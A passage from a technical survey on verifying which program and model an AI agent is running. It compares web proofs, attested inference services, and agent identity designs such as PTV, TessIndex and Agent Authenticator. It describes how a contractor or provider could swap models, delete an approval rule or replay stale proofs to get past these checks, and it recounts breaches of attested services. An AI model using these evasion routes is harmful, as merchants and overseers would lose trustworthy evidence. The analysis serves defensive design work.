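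| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The researchers report that a call with a web proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That is right for the first call (1.2 to 1.8 times) and, with Claude Haiku 4.5, for the average over 32 calls (about 2.3 times). By the 32nd call, however, the ratio was above three for four of the five models and nearly eight for Ministral 3B. The proof added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to that call for every model, so the ratio was highest for the fastest models.

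The delay grows because each request to a chat model repeats the whole conversation so far, and the host and notary have to prepare a connection large enough to carry it. Preparing one connection for a six-call session took about ten seconds, and the notary could not handle more calls. The researchers switched to a new connection for each call and prepared the next ones while the model was answering. Setup then took 1.5 seconds, and the session could reach 32 calls.

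For the purchasing agent, proofs would add about 80 seconds over the 32 calls, which hardly matters for a $48,000 order. But its requests would be much longer than 500 bytes. A 3,000-word system prompt is about 18 KB, and the public notary accepted 4 KB per session. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB, which a few price lists could fill. Summarizing older parts of the conversation would help, as the researchers suggest, but the summary would need its own proof.

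Their machines also had a very fast connection, with the notary 5 to 10 milliseconds away. The joint method sends roughly 30 MB between host and notary before the handshake begins. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB reply took the joint method 14.5 seconds over a home cable connection and 3.6 seconds over fiber. Proxy mode took 1.6 seconds over cable and 1.0 over fiber. A contractor with a server in its office would see delays closer to these.

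### A trading agent

VeriTrade, the researchers' test case, is an agent that periodically makes decisions about a cryptocurrency portfolio. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, and trades on the CoW Swap exchange. A TEE proxy attests to the market data, which is public. A web proof covers the call to Claude because that call includes the account password and perhaps a private prompt. VeriTrade publishes the trace with each trade, and anyone can check it against the identity document.

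Over 20 runs, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a web proof and 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model call. The researchers kept the web proof because it protects the password and the prompt better, and they considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable for an agent that trades at intervals.

Investors in such an agent would know that its operator had not written the trades by hand, but not whether the operator had requested ten decisions and published only the one it liked. *VET Your Agent* acknowledges this, and also that its proofs do not show that they are recent, so a host can present an old one. The paper suggests timestamps or a public source of random numbers. In a purchase, the host could include the merchant's nonce in the last request to the model, where the web proof would cover it.

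### Providers that attest or sign their replies

If providers signed their replies, the merchant would not need a notary. The contractor could not alter a reply without invalidating its signature, which could also cover the request and the model's name. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a way to verify transcripts of conversations with models, reports that existing platforms offer no reliable way to establish what a model generated, in what context and when. Signatures would fill that gap, but the merchant would still have to trust the provider's claim about which weights it ran. Better evidence about the weights requires the provider to produce cryptographic proofs or run its models in attested hardware.

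Several smaller providers took the second route in 2026. 0G (2026) runs open-weight models such as GLM-5 on Intel and NVIDIA hardware in confidential mode. Each server generates a signing key inside the TEE at startup and signs every reply with it, and attestation reports tie the key to the hardware. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* advertises a receipt for each reply that covers the GPU, the container, the model and the response. NEAR AI sends its attestation evidence to a service run by Intel, so customers no longer depend on NEAR's own check. According to Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*, Brave verifies NEAR AI's evidence for DeepSeek V3.1 on behalf of people using its browser assistant and shows them a green label.

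*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere now offers confidential computing and plans to publish its serving software for auditors. OpenAI is testing a private service of this kind, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services. Anthropic reports that an internal prototype running on its production systems checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights.

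Most of these products promise privacy, but evidence that nobody can read a prompt does not necessarily identify the model. To do that, the evidence must also include a hash of the weights. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format, a signed receipt from inside the TEE that binds the model's identity to hashes of the request and the reply. It is a draft by one author, so providers may adopt a different format.

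Attested services have also been breached. Between November 6 and 8, 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's protected machines. The model-serving software had an administrative function with no password, and a flaw in NEAR's proxy let an outside request reach it. An intrusion like this doesn't change the startup measurements, so a customer's check would still have passed. In a separate breach at Phala, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack.

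### Who swapped the model?

The merchant's order for sixty laptops could come from a cheaper model in two ways. Either the contractor pointed its program at a smaller model, or the program requested the registered model and the provider ran a smaller one.

A web proof for each call exposes the contractor's swap, because either the model name in the request or the server that received it doesn't match the identity document. The contractor could try to get around this by having the small model write the order and then asking the registered model to repeat it word for word, which would produce a genuine web proof. The merchant would detect this only by checking that the registered function built the entire request from the earlier conversation, which means reading the conversation or leaving that check to the school.

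The conversation also has to start from a message the contractor cannot edit. If the school's request for sixteen laptops is unsigned, the contractor can enter "sixty" instead and still get a valid trace from the registered model.

When the provider swaps the model, all the checks pass. The request names the registered model, the certificate belongs to the right company, and the reply carries the name that the merchant expects. The contractor is honest in this case and probably knows no more about the swap than the school does.

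Outsiders can still test the provider's replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for detecting providers that send only some of their requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in temperature and other settings, but these shift the whole batch of replies, while a substitute model adds individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The method detected low rates of substitution with a small number of queries. However, it tests a provider's general practice, so the merchant could not use it to determine which model wrote this order.

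How much this matters depends on the provider. A large company with a reputation to protect has little reason to interfere with one school's laptops, so VET's assumption of an honest provider seems fair for such a company. A little-known reseller that competes on price has an obvious motive to substitute models. If the school used an open-weight model on an attested service, it could put the hash of the weights in the registration record, and the merchant could compare that hash with the receipt for each reply. This check would reveal a smaller model whether the contractor or the provider had chosen it, as long as the hardware and the serving software were sound. However, the school could not use the strongest models, because their weights are not public.

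## What current identity designs check and what they postpone

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can check at least part of a running agent against its record, but most agent identity designs do not require them when the agent acts. Three designs covered earlier make this check after registration. ATI does so on every request, BAID while the agent works, and dstack before its key service releases a key. Most of the others check once, before the agent starts work, or leave the check to someone else.

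### Checks at registration

InterSAGE's registry checks the code package only when it issues an Agent Identity Card, and the design's TEE tier protects the signing key but not the program that uses it. Zou and colleagues write that a TEE typically anchors the kernel and that "deployment attestation records" could help settle a claim that a kernel was compromised, but they don't describe those records. At best, the records would show that the kernel was genuine, but not whether the program asking it for signatures was.

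Zou and colleagues set out only the framework in this paper and leave formal proofs, speed measurements, implementation details and attack tests to companion papers. They do not list a check on the running code among the postponed work or give a reason for its absence. One of their design principles may explain the omission. They want InterSAGE to work in the cloud, on small devices and on isolated networks, so its core cannot depend on special hardware, although operators may add it.

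*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) uses a TEE during registration. The agent's creator chooses predicates, which are rules about what a successful task must produce, and the agent performs a dummy task inside the TEE. Several verifiers check the output against the predicates. If they agree, a blockchain stores the proof and the agent's status becomes "verified".

This attestation shows that some program passed the test on genuine hardware that day, but not that the same program takes orders afterward. The registered description's required fields include the agent's name, skills, network addresses and prices, but not a hash of its code, prompt or model. A merchant who later obtained an attestation quote from the purchasing agent would have nothing in the record to compare it with.

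After registration, TessIndex mainly checks results. Verifiers compare evidence from each task with the predicates, and the customer's payment stays in escrow until enough of them agree. If a predicate required a staff member's signature on large orders, verifiers would catch the contractor's deleted approval rule without looking at the prompt, but they would miss it if the predicate only confirmed delivery of sixty laptops.

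Goenka and colleagues report no measurements. They leave cost, speed and resistance to attacks, including replays of expired attestations, for later work, and they now prefer testing the architecture to extending it. They also suggest that agents that execute code may eventually need attestations of their runtime environment.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and validation. A developer can combine it with TEE evidence, as Phala's tutorial recommends. A registry entry can record that someone checked an attestation, but it cannot show what is running when an order arrives, so the merchant would still need a new attestation quote from the agent.

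### Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) adapts passkeys to agents. A passkey is a sign-in key that a phone or computer keeps in protected hardware and uses only after its owner confirms, for example with a fingerprint. An agent can't give a fingerprint, so a separate program, the authenticator, holds a different key for each service and signs on the agent's behalf. A person uses their own passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval.

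The design checks the agent more or less closely depending on where the agent runs. In the cloud, a key service releases the agent's keys only after an attestation of its environment matches an expected measurement, and the credentials last for one task. On a laptop, the authenticator signs only for processes it launched and checks their code signatures where the operating system allows. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature, and that an administrator can defeat the laptop check.

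The merchant doesn't see these measurements. It sees an assurance level:

- **AL0:** the keys are in ordinary software.
- **AL1:** the operating system guards the keys without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- **AL2:** a dedicated chip holds the keys, but the host's software is not isolated.
- **AL3:** a TEE holds the keys and isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured.

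With a single scale, merchants don't have to learn every vendor's attestation format. The scale also reveals fewer hardware details that services could use to link an agent's visits to different sites. But a merchant can't tell from AL3 which version of the agent is running. The registered purchasing agent and the copy without the approval rule could both reach AL3 if whoever sets the expected measurement accepts both. Ganesan doesn't say who is responsible for setting it.

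The design would still handle the $48,000 order well, mostly without checking the agent. Suppose the school's mandate requires fresh approval for any order above $20,000. The authenticator sends a summary of the order to a staff member's phone, the staff member signs it with a passkey, and the merchant verifies the signature. Deleting the rule from the prompt would not bypass approval, because the merchant refuses large orders without the signature. A careful staff member would notice sixty laptops instead of sixteen, or a strange delivery address if the summary includes it. The contractor's repaired price-list tool would cause no trouble if it ran on a laptop, but in the cloud it would change the measurement.

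Much depends on the staff member reading the summary, and Ganesan lists approval fatigue as an open problem. Orders below $20,000 would go through on the mandate alone. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so there are no figures for its speed or how people respond to the prompts.

### Drafts at the IETF

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The drafts on agent identity are therefore proposals, not standards.

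*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) starts from the application integrity gap, which is that common identity systems do not verify which model an agent runs. In PTV, the relying party sends a nonce when it needs to make a decision. The agent returns either hardware evidence or a zero-knowledge proof, and a verifier checks it. Damodaran recommends rejecting evidence more than 300 seconds old. Of the designs in this section, PTV has the best timing for a merchant, because the merchant could ask for evidence with every large order.

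It is much less clear what the evidence would cover. Damodaran states that PTV does not detect a replacement of the model's weights after enrollment, even though it is meant to show that the agent is running an authorized model. Whether a check catches a swap depends on what the agent measures and when, but the April 2026 draft treats the evidence as a string of bytes with unspecified contents. Its example of a claim to prove is that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. A contractor could satisfy that claim with a stored copy of the registered file, as in BAID. Damodaran's March draft specified a hardware measurement, register 0 of a TPM, but that register covers the machine's boot firmware and not the agent.

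PTV also lets a proxy attest on behalf of devices with no security chip, such as old industrial controllers. That evidence would mainly be about the proxy rather than the device. If a model's hash is not on the approved list, the suggested remedy is to update the list, which would be the wrong fix for the contractor's cheaper model.

Damodaran treats changes in an agent's behavior after enrollment as a separate problem that signed records of the agent's actions are meant to address. The draft postpones three parts of this approach: a standard format for behavioral fingerprints, a registered label for them, and a working public log that different organizations can share.

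*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) lists code attestation as one of four kinds of attestation an agent needs. The operator or an attestation service would sign a statement that the agent's code has a known hash. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can sign false statements, and the framework defines no protocol for code attestation. Instead, an agent carries a "passport" with its name, version number and public key. A service checks the passport, the agent's trust level, its permissions, the context of the request and any revocation, but not the agent's code.

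Sharif's sample passport is valid for three months. The coding agents in Paixão and colleagues' data changed their instructions or tool definitions about seven times a month, so one of them could change about twenty times before such a passport expired.

According to Ganesan, the AI Identity Management System, an IETF working group document, treats agents as workloads and builds on existing identity standards. In Ganesan's reading, it does not bind an agent's key to a device or to a person's passkey.

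### Running the agent yourself

The school could avoid the question by running the agent itself. *WebAgents* describes a system in which a creator publishes a signed package and the user's own software, the runtime, verifies and runs it. The package contains a workflow, written instructions, tool declarations and policies, but no executable code. The user chooses the model, approves the tools and sets the budget.

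The runtime then writes a *Run Plan*, which records the exact package, its signer, the chosen model and the approved tools. Just before execution, it checks all of these again and does not proceed if any has changed. If the school ran the purchasing agent this way, the contractor could still write the prompt but could not edit it after the school approved it.

The researchers tested the checks with 716 deliberate violations, such as altered packages and calls to models outside the plan. The runtime blocked every one and accepted all 295 legitimate runs. When they turned off the final recheck, the runtime blocked only 31% of the violations that involved changes to an approved plan. This result supports checking at the time of use as well as at approval. The tests used two workflows and simulated outside services, and the researchers had written both the checks and the violations, so the 100%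 block rate is not an estimate of how well the system would stop a real attacker.

The checks take little time. On a laptop-class processor, the median time before a run started was 59 milliseconds for a meeting planner and 489 milliseconds for a travel agent, excluding time spent on the download and the user's decisions. Verifying the signature took less than half a millisecond.

All this assumes that the runtime is trustworthy, which is reasonable when the user owns it. The merchant still gets no proof of what the school is running, but it now deals with its own customer and no longer has to trust a contractor. The school would have to run the software and pay for the model. It would also see the contractor's whole package, so the contractor would have to keep any private methods on a server, where the school could not check them. The paper lists outside attestations as a later extension.

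### The designs side by side

| Design | When someone checks the agent | Who checks | Evidence | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues | When the registry issues the card | Registry | Hash of the code package and the developer's signature | The running program, prompt and model |
| TessIndex, by Goenka and colleagues | During a test task at registration | Group of verifiers | TEE attestation and task output | Whether the same agent takes later orders |
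| ERC-8004 with TEE evidence | When a party validates the agent | That party | Attestation of the agent's environment | Changes since then, and software outside the measurement |
| Agent Authenticator in the cloud, by Ganesan | Before the release of keys for a task | Key service | Attestation of the environment | Later changes in memory, and a model elsewhere |
| Agent Authenticator on a laptop | At each signature | Authenticator on the same machine | Which process launched the agent, and sometimes its code signature | Tampering by an administrator |
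| PTV, by Damodaran | At each decision, if the relying party asks | Verifier | Hardware evidence or a zero-knowledge proof | Weights replaced after enrollment |
| Agent Identity Framework, by Sharif | Not specified | Operator or attestation service | Signed statement of the code's hash | Whether the statement is true |
| *WebAgents* | Immediately before each run | User's own runtime | Hashes and signature of the package | The weights of a model behind an API |

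### Why designers postpone the check

Seven obstacles come up in these designs or follow from them. Some need only engineering work, while others have no good solution yet.

**Proving cost.** In the March draft, Damodaran promised a zero-knowledge proof for every use of the model and gave a median proving time of 187 milliseconds. That is implausible for a large language model, since FlashProve, one of the fastest systems, takes about a minute to prove a single token of output. The figure might be right for a short configuration file. The April draft describes it as a preliminary, illustrative result from a prototype and no longer promises a proof per use. The March draft's benchmarks also deserve some caution because its sample model hash has 65 hexadecimal digits, one more than SHA-256 produces. The cost of proving is mostly an engineering problem, and it is already affordable for a $48,000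 order with an open-weight model.

Laptops usually reach only AL2 on Ganesan's scale, and many small devices have no security chip. Suitable servers are easy and fairly cheap to rent. No one has yet solved the problem of protecting a processor from someone who physically controls it, so for now the remedy is to keep it in a guarded data center.

*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each handle attestation well within their own clouds, but that no standard carries an agent's attested identity from one cloud to another. A general format for the evidence exists, the IETF's Entity Attestation Token. Ganesan uses it, while Damodaran leaves a detailed mapping to a later draft. Reference values are further behind, because none of the designs in the table establishes a common way to publish expected measurements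 for agents. Solving these problems requires engineering and agreement between companies, but no new science.

A contractor can keep its code secret and still let others check, by comparing hashes, that the agent is the registered one. Secrecy is a bigger problem when the merchant wants to know whether the code is any good. It is still an open question how far an auditor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can settle that.

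Even AL3 covers only the environment in which the agent runs, so it doesn't cover a model behind another company's API. *WebAgents* has the same limit. Its runtime fixed the choice of an OpenAI model but could not identify the weights that produced the responses. For closed models the obstacle is largely commercial, because only the provider can produce the evidence.

Agents are updated frequently, and each new version needs a new reference value. TessIndex records a new hash when the agent's description changes and asks owners to renew their registration periodically. Ordinary software tools could automate much of this, but deciding whether a change is harmless is harder and still requires a person's review.

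Most services do not require simpler evidence either. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replays. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual standard for granting limited access.

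Payment companies have more reason to care about agent identity. According to the Confidential Computing Summit talk, agent payment schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Google all call for verifiable identity, but none specifies a hardware root of trust. Zou and colleagues also expect a chicken-and-egg problem, since agents have little reason to support an identity system that few others use. Better cryptography alone won't create demand. Sharif compares the situation to HTTPS, which became nearly universal only after browsers, cloud companies and certificate authorities pushed for it.

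### Attested agents already in use

A fair objection is that companies can already deploy attested agents, so leaving out the check is often a choice. With dstack and an open-weight model, a contractor could run the whole purchasing agent in an attested environment this year.

Most services running today, such as those of 0G, Phala and NEAR AI, attest to models rather than whole agents. Attested agents seem to be little used. In the Confidential Computing Summit talk, the speaker said that confidential hardware is in production but agent identity built on it is only partial, and conceded that identities bound to a TEE do not exist "at scale". This concession is more convincing because the speaker was promoting the technology and had good reason to name a large deployment.

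The talk includes a payment agent running in Microsoft's confidential containers as a "Production Example" but gives no number of users or transactions. An appendix describes the connection between attestation and agent identity as a proposal under public review, not a shipped feature. The speaker claims that this architecture makes one real prompt injection attack impossible, but acknowledges on another appendix slide that attestation does not stop prompt injection.

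Larger companies seem to be starting with ordinary software identity. Uber, the talk's example, issues an identity to each agent through SPIRE and tracks which engineer delegated the work, but does not run SPIRE inside a TEE. Stopping there is sensible within one company, because the people who run the agents also bear the losses. The case for attestation is stronger when a business accepts large orders from another company's agents without human approval.
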